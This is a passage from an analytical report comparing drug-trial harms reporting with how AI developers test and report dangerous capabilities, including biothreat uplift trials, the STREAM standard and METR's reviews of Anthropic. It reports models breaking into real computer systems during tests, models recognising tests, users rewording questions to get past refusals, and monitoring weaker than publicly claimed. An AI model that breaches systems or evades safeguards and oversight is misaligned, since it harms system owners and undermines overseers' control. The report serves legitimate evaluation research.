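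Reporting may also have been improving before the guidance. Suppose the share of articles that describe how staff collected data on harms rises from 30% in 2000 to 40% in 2004 and 50% in 2008. Comparing 2004 with 2008 would suggest that the guidance raised the share by 10 percentage points, but the share would have risen that much anyway if the earlier trend had continued.

The kind of trial can also change over time. The three MDMA trials published before 2014 scored between 21% and 47% against the revised checklist, while the five published from 2018 onwards scored between 50% and 64%. But the later group includes two larger trials that the sponsor ran to support an application to the FDA, in which staff monitored certain events at the agency's request. Seven of the eight trials predate the 2022 revision, so the revision could not have caused the rise.

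A survey soon after 2004 would tend to hide any benefit of the guidance, because many articles published in 2006 described trials designed before 2004. If staff in those trials had kept no record of how they questioned patients, the authors could not have supplied it later, however closely they followed the guidance.

Surveyors' expectations can also affect the scores. Someone who believes reporting has improved may read a vague sentence more generously in a newer article. Only two of the seven surveys that Hodkinson and colleagues reviewed clearly hid each article's authors and journal from the scorers.

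Comparing journals in the same period avoids some of these problems. In the nose surgery review, articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT met an average of 38% of the items, compared with 34% in other journals. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Endorsement may mean only a line in the instructions to authors, so this comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if editors insisted on the checklist. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites evidence that articles in endorsing journals are better reported in general, although such journals may also attract more careful authors.

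An experiment would give a clearer answer. Editors could randomly assign submitted articles to the usual review or to one in which someone checks every harms item and returns the article if any is missing. Raters who did not know which review each article had received could then score the published versions. Even this would measure only the effect on writing, since the trials would already be over.

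### CONSORT 2025 and what journals enforce

For most of this period, few journals told authors about the harms guidance. Hodkinson and colleagues cite a survey in which 19 of the 41 journals with online instructions mentioned the main CONSORT checklist and none mentioned the harms extension. Phillips and colleagues found that, among the journals they surveyed, only the *Lancet* referred to the extension in its instructions to authors. They knew of no journal that required authors to submit the harms checklist, although most asked for the main one.

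The latest version of the main checklist may therefore matter more than either version of the extension. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out 30 items, two of which deal only with harms. One is new and covers how the researchers defined and assessed harms, including whether they looked for them systematically. The other covers "all harms or unintended events in each group". The previous version covered all important harms, which left authors to decide what was important.

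The accompanying explanation goes further. It strongly discourages authors from using a threshold to choose which harms to report and suggests putting the full list in supplementary material. That would have exposed a harm such as the restlessness in the earlier invented example, which coders had spread over five terms that each fell below 5%. Authors should also:

- separate the harms that staff looked for in every patient from those that patients volunteered;
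- report the first kind even if no cases occurred;
- say who coded the events and whether the coders knew which treatment each patient had received;
- give the numbers of deaths and of withdrawals due to harms in each group.

The main checklist now covers methods as well as results, so authors who complete it must address how staff looked for harms. But authors usually complete a checklist by writing a page number beside each item, and an editor still has to check that the page contains the information. Articles in journals that endorse CONSORT have often failed to meet its older requirements. It is too early to judge the 2025 version, because most articles published in 2026 describe trials planned before it existed.

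Hodkinson and colleagues could not tell whether poor reporting came from authors not knowing about the guidance or from journals not applying it. The two causes need different remedies, because moving the harms items into the main checklist should help authors who did not know about them but will do little about editors who accept incomplete articles.

### Limits of any reporting standard

A reporting standard specifies what authors should write about a trial they have already run. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that the checklist "does not specify correct methods to be applied universally". A trial report could comply by stating clearly that staff never asked patients about side effects and listing the two complaints that patients volunteered. Readers would know not to treat the trial as evidence of safety, but they would still have little information about the drug's side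 effects. Reporting standards for AI tests have the same limitation, since a developer could comply by accurately describing a test that used weak prompts.

An article can comply with the request to report zero events and still mislead. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues cite a review of 97 trials of psychological treatments for chronic back pain. Only about 20% of the trials reported on adverse events, and most of those reported that none had occurred. Zero events is hard to believe, because some people fall ill during any trial of reasonable size. If each patient had a 20% chance of an adverse event, the rate on placebo in the paracetamol trial, the chance that none of 50 patients would have one is about 1 in 70,000. More likely, nobody asked the patients, or the researchers counted only events they blamed on the treatment.

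A checklist also cannot reveal events that authors left out. For five of the MDMA trials, ClinicalTrials.gov listed 1,487 non-serious adverse events, while the articles listed 661. Researchers had to obtain and reanalyse the patients' data from six trials of gabapentin, the epilepsy drug, to find important harms that the articles had not disclosed. Under a new item in CONSORT 2025, authors should state where and how others can access such data, but they can meet it by saying that the data are not available.

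Reporting rules could still improve how staff look for harms in future trials. Researchers who know they will have to publish their questions may choose better ones, and a sponsor may not want to admit in print that staff only waited for complaints. But if editors and regulators accept "we relied on spontaneous reports" as readily as a full account of weekly questioning, the sponsor has little reason to pay for the questioning.

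## Randomised studies of whether AI models help people do dangerous tasks

Uplift studies, the AI tests most like a drug trial, usually compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic argues for this comparison because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

Few developers run such studies. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, which had published a study of an older model 18 months earlier.

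### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, designed the tasks, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

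On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

Critics objected that this result depended on the correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI applied the correction because it measured five outcomes on five tasks in two sets of people. It concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. If the company corrected for all 50 combinations, the threshold for significance fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. With 25 people per group, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) would then fall from about 80% to about 20%.

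The objection is good, because total accuracy was an obvious main outcome and OpenAI could have named it in advance. But choosing it after seeing the results would also have been a fault, since that could have overstated the uplift. The study is best read as weak evidence of a modest uplift. OpenAI wrote that in tests of dangerous abilities, false negatives may do much more harm than false positives.

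OpenAI listed other weaknesses, most of which would have lowered the measured uplift. The sample was too small to detect anything but very large effects. People worked alone for at most five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools. Everyone with access to the model had training in how to use it, but some never used it. The biologists had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals, which may be one reason the students gained less. The completeness scores could have overstated the uplift, because a model writes down more detail than a person who has found the same information.

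The tasks tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. OpenAI noted that much of the information was already easy to find online, and that a lack of laboratory access and skill was more likely to be the main obstacle.

Some readers took the result to be stronger than it was. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong began *OpenAI report also finds no effect*. "Also" referred to an experiment by the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI and RAND may both have overstated their results, since RAND had tested only people's ability to plan.

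### Anthropic's trials in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. They received no specific guidance on using the tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not mention random assignment.

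The control group scored an average of 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Every plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The higher threshold was unreachable, because even a perfect score would have been only 4 times the control group's 25%.

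The trial was also too small to show whether the true uplift was above or below 2.8. Anthropic gives a range of plus or minus 13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group but does not say what the range represents. The most favourable reading is that the ranges are standard deviations. If so, and if each group had nine people, the trial would probably have detected an uplift of about 1.6 times, but the confidence interval for Opus 4 would still run from about 1.8 to 3.6. One person's score could also change the estimate substantially. If one of nine people in the control group had scored 70%, leaving that person out would raise the uplift from 2.5 to about 3.3.

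Anthropic judged that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out a dangerous level of help, although the measured uplift was below 2.8, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Later trials tested people with more training. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which 20 molecular biologists with doctorates wrote plans for new kinds of biological work, some with a model and some without. Those with a model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be both highly creative and likely to succeed. In another trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol that graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work.

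| Model people used | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from an April 2026 Anthropic report. It compared 12 people using that model with 10 using Opus 4.6 and 6 using only the internet. The Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group. Comparisons with the older models are less certain because people had different amounts of time.

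Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing ability. In February, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. Opus 4.6 did not meet either threshold. Two months later, Mythos Preview met the old one but not the new one. The change is sensible because a protocol with four critical failures would not work, but a threshold that moves as models approach it is a poor early warning.

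Anthropic called some of its other exercises uplift trials even though they had no control group. In one, all ten participants had Mythos Preview. In another, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, five teams of three rated how much Claude Mythos 5 had helped them, but people can't easily judge how they would have done without a model. In an exercise from the same report, three generalist and three specialist biologists each worked on a plan to protect crops with an expert in using AI models. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three of the specialists' teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. That may be right, but no team worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would otherwise have won.

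### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill directly. Over 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together imitated making a virus but used harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

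| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (about 1.02 to 1.60) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all five combined | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

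The main result is based on only nine successes, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and chose the trial's size to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. The confidence interval still includes the uplift they had planned for, which was slightly more than double.

The absolute numbers are more reassuring. By a rough calculation, the data rule out more than about 7 extra successes per 100 people, so the models of mid-2025 did not make success common among novices in eight weeks. It is still unknown whether they made rare successes somewhat less rare, which matters if a single success could be disastrous.

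People with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at every step, and someone who fails early is missing from all the later ones. Together with the results on growing cells, the higher completion rates suggest a modest benefit.

The models might have helped more skilled users more. Everyone received four hours of general training before the researchers assigned them to groups, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Yet 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. These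 opposite changes are a good reason to distrust trials that rely on people's own ratings of how much models help.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, simplified some tasks, and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others or start with more skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

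Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial. The Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation of major AI developers, funded it. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several developers helped with design and operations. The developers so had some influence, but much less than in a test of their own. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and published their code. They did lower the standard for success on one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

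### The same generation of models on computer tasks

Models of about the same age gave novices a large advantage on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the study, and its main text names no outside funder. Novices with access to models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

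The models had their usual safeguards, but about 90% of users showed no sign of difficulty getting past these safeguards. The models improved users' performance on every set of problems except a long virology task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific article for that task, so the model had less to add.

The study had two weaknesses. Ten of the 57 people did most of the written problems, alternating between working with and without models instead of following a random order, and a few found test questions posted online. Neither problem seems large enough to explain such a wide gap. The tasks more likely explain the difference from the laboratory trial, since a model can answer a written question but cannot do the physical lab work.

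Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had their help. On one set of problems, the models averaged 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The novices were evidently not using the models' full abilities, so an uplift study with inexperienced users can miss an ability that the model already has. It may still correctly measure how much the model would help such users at the time.

### How quickly a null result goes out of date

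The 2025 and 2026 studies are good evidence that models help people plan biological work and answer questions about it. They are much less informative about whether people can then do the work, because only one large trial has tested this, and few of its participants succeeded. None of the studies is good evidence that a model gives no help.

Even a precise null result would apply only to the models tested. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, uplift was 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4, though the same company report described both models. A reassuring result for one would have been poor evidence about the other.

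Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of new releases. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session. Their participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, so most of the evidence concerns older models. By the time the article appeared, Anthropic had reported on Opus 4.6. By September 2026 it had also introduced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, followed by Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two models in its *System Card* (2026).

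Developers do not repeat the human trials for every model. In July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable in this area than Mythos 5. Skipping the trials saves time and money, but the conclusion then depends on how well automated scores predict what people can do with a model. In 2025, high scores did not lead to clear success in the laboratory.

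A repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models would be more informative if researchers chose progress through the steps as a main outcome from the start. Many people complete the early steps, so researchers could detect an improvement there long before enough novices finished the whole sequence to allow a comparison.

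## Audits and outside reviews of AI developers' capability test reports

Human trials of AI models are slow and rare, so developers rely mostly on automated tests that they design, run and report themselves. Outsiders have checked this work mainly by scoring the published reports against checklists. METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, has also reviewed some of Anthropic's claims using private information. These checks cover only a few companies, but they have revealed several of the faults that researchers found in drug trials.

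### Weak elicitation and tests that are too easy

A model's score depends on the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers give it. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 for a model on a test of AI research skill. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Extra attempts can easily make that much difference, because a model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

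The example comes from the 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which argues that companies underestimate their models. In another of its examples, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.24, so the choice of tester mattered far more than the change of model. Anthropic fairly cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but readers then need to know what Anthropic did differently. The essay's examples are hand-picked, so they show that weak elicitation happens but not how often.

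Allowing a model more attempts doesn't always make a test more realistic. A programmer can run eight versions of a program and keep the one that works, but someone with eight different sets of instructions for growing a virus may be unable to tell which is right. For that person, the score from a single attempt is a more accurate measure of how much the model would help.

Developers acknowledge that their tests may understate what a model can do. In its report on o3, OpenAI said that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The essay also found that Anthropic reported results from one attempt at AI research tasks, though it had at one time planned to allow ten. Calling a score a lower bound is honest, but it weakens any claim that the model is safe,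 because a model that can answer at least 40% of the questions may be able to answer 80%.

A test can also be too easy to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR concluded that it needed harder tasks to establish what Mythos 5 could not do. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that by August, models scored too close to the maximum on Anthropic's own best tests of AI research skill for the tests to measure further progress. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become harder, in part because models increasingly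 recognise tests.

### Testing with safeguards on and off

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 60% of them, whether or not it could answer them correctly. It will score 32%, and a reader who sees only that score could mistake refusal for inability. Anyone who gets around the refusals, for example by rewording the questions, will have a model that answers 80% correctly.

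Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want companies to report test results from both before and after safeguards are added. The first set measures what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second measures how well they work. To illustrate the idea, they tested four models on chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

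| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount, but o1 refused requests far more often. A company that reported only knowledge would therefore make the two look equally risky. If it reported only refusals, o1 would look no more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew much less. These figures are only an illustration, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, and a model that complies with a request may still give a useless answer.

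They also compared what companies published. OpenAI reported results before and after safeguards for o1, Anthropic reported only results before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta said in one sentence that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Part of this comparison was out of date when it appeared in July 2025, because it describes OpenAI's report on o3 as still to come, and OpenAI had published that report in April.

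Testing without safeguards has since become normal at least for hacking ability, where Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard practice. The results of such tests remain important after release because safeguards can fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

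### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

Roche coded diarrhoea in the orlistat trials as "liquid stools", and an AI developer is similarly free to decide what a test score means. Reed and colleagues examined reports on three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds but kept them internal. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine them into a decision.

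Developers have some reason to avoid rigid rules, because nobody yet knows how well capability tests predict real danger. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only that companies publish in advance an indicative list of results that would suggest higher risk. A company could still depart from its list, but it would have to explain why.

Without such a list, a company can quietly change how it interprets a test. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that the LAB-Bench biology questions could no longer rule out dangerous abilities because models scored too well on them. According to the 2025 essay, Anthropic's next report cited the fact that the new models scored below the LAB-Bench threshold, but didn't mention the earlier statement.

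AI companies' safety frameworks set out their general rules for assessing and controlling severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

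Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity, and most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" to describe major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its rules. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

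These scores are for written commitments, and a company with a vague policy may still test carefully. Stelling and colleagues also judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones, so low scores are not surprising. Vagueness matters most when someone later tries to check a company's decision. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". The threat of a fine may also discourage companies from making more precise commitments.

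A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much wording can matter when a result is close to a threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress, relative to the pace before AI sped up the research, as a sign that AI self-improvement may be becoming dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its threshold for automated AI research among those updated since the previous report in February, so the rule was at most about six months old when the company applied it.

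In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that it was less confident about this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

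The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Readers of the public version learned which side of the threshold Anthropic's best estimate fell on, but not how close it was. Readers of a drug trial article are in the same position when it reports that a difference was not significant but gives no confidence interval.

### The STREAM standard and what model reports leave out

STREAM lists what to report about tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, as CONSORT does for drug trials. Its first version has 28 criteria for reports on sets of test questions, though not all apply to every test. Authors should explain which threat a test is relevant to and give an example question. They should give the number of questions and say who or what graded the answers, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how they elicited its best performance.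 They should give the uncertainty in the score and compare the score with that of human experts. They should also explain what the results mean, what would have changed their conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

Reed and colleagues scored the o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports against this standard. They gave partial credit for the minimum information and full credit for most or all of the detail.

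| Report and test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3, questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long written questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Opus 4, the test with the highest count | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tests with the highest count | 5 of 19 |
| Best practice found anywhere in the three reports | 16 of 23 |

At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and no report even partly met seven others. No report included an example question or a full account of elicitation. Both omissions make a low score hard to interpret. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether answering them required simple facts or difficult planning.

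Companies may worry that such details would help attackers or competitors, or that future models would learn the questions in training. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed, and showing the full elicitation method to an independent party that can vouch for it. That would deal with most of the danger, although outsiders would have to trust that party.

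Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology skills, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers used a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had apparently hidden the improvement, just as counting everyone with any adverse event hid orlistat's effects because almost all the participants had one. OpenAI did say which version it used, and the test's makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report appeared.

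Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of that test. Even so, the results look considerably less reassuring with the human scores included.

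The audit has limits. All three auditors helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed, though the auditors sent the companies their judgements and considered any objections. The auditors also chose unusually detailed reports, so other developers' reports were probably worse at the time. Reporting may have changed since spring 2025, and the auditors' impression was that it was becoming more detailed.

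The 2025 essay makes the more basic complaint that even the published results often don't support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain how it knew they had not already reached that point. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biological tests the company reported. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet enable progress through the key stages consistently or completely, but didn't say what score would have led it to a different conclusion.

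The companies do not appear to have published a detailed reply. One reader of the essay defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that short tests don't require the memory and continuous learning that real projects do, so high scores exaggerate a model's practical usefulness. The laboratory trial with 153 novices gives this argument some support, since models that did well on written tests did not clearly help the novices complete the core tasks. But a developer that relies on this argument should make it openly and say what evidence would show that a model is dangerous, if a high test score would not.

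Academic researchers, as well as companies, report AI tests poorly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 21% of the full articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, disclosed whether that feature was on. Only 18% gave the date of the test. Academic drug trials also often report harms badly, so such omissions can occur without a commercial interest. However, most of the audited papers did not test for dangerous abilities and came from researchers with no product to release.

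### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

Reviewers can use checklists to find missing information, but not to determine whether a company's conclusion is right. In three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, METR tried to determine whether the company's conclusions were right.

| Review | Evidence available | Anthropic's conclusion | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report and some private material | Accepted | Inadequate |
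| October, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Probably right | "Far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November, on automated research | The private report, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Accepted, but the warning threshold might already have been crossed | Mostly redacted |

In the May review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is the same mistake as assuming that a patient who did not mention a side effect did not have one.

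METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. The lack of reports is useful evidence here because the automation of a whole field would be hard to miss, but it would be weak evidence about anything easy to overlook. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report after the review, so outside criticism seems to have had some effect.

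The October review covered misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

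The review is relevant to capability tests because METR agreed mainly on the ground that the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the models were more capable than the tests indicated, much of the reassurance about misalignment would also disappear. Four months earlier, METR's own tests had failed to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so its view that the models' abilities were limited was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence rather than a measurement.

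In the November review, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026. Most of the team put the pace on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined benchmark index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This range extends well below and well above Anthropic's threshold, so access to private data did not settle whether the company had crossed it.

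### What outside reviewers can see

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds data, whereas METR sees what a developer agrees to show it. For the October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions.

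METR had much better access for the November review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, although they neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models themselves. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

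Anthropic's reason is plausible, because faster competitors could worsen the risks as well as cost the company money. But readers can't check METR's judgement, just as they couldn't have checked Anthropic's. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. People who distrusted the account of the drug trial Study 329 could eventually count the adverse events again from the patients' records, but outsiders have no comparable records for most AI tests.

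Some critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models. It also publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that it doesn't merely approve what it is shown, though it is unknown whether a reviewer with fewer ties to AI companies would have been harsher.

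Anthropic has since loosened some of its control. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The November review shows that reviewers who are free to publish a conclusion may still be unable to publish the evidence for it.

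Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This much wider search makes the count of four considerably more believable.

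METR's three reviews all concern Anthropic, which volunteered for them. Anthropic's safety framework also scored highest of the twelve, so its tests may be better than average. Court documents have the opposite bias, because they come from drug companies that were sued. METR's reviews can't show how often other developers reach conclusions that their evidence doesn't support.

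## Where drug harms and dangerous capabilities differ

Vague questions, lenient classification of results and unpublished evidence weaken tests of AI models as well as drug trials, so the reporting of harms in drug trials looks like the closest analogue for a developer's finding that its model lacks a dangerous capability. But models differ from drugs, and AI developers from drug companies. Most of these differences make a developer's reassuring result less trustworthy than a drug company's, though a few make it more trustworthy.

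### Abilities that someone has to draw out

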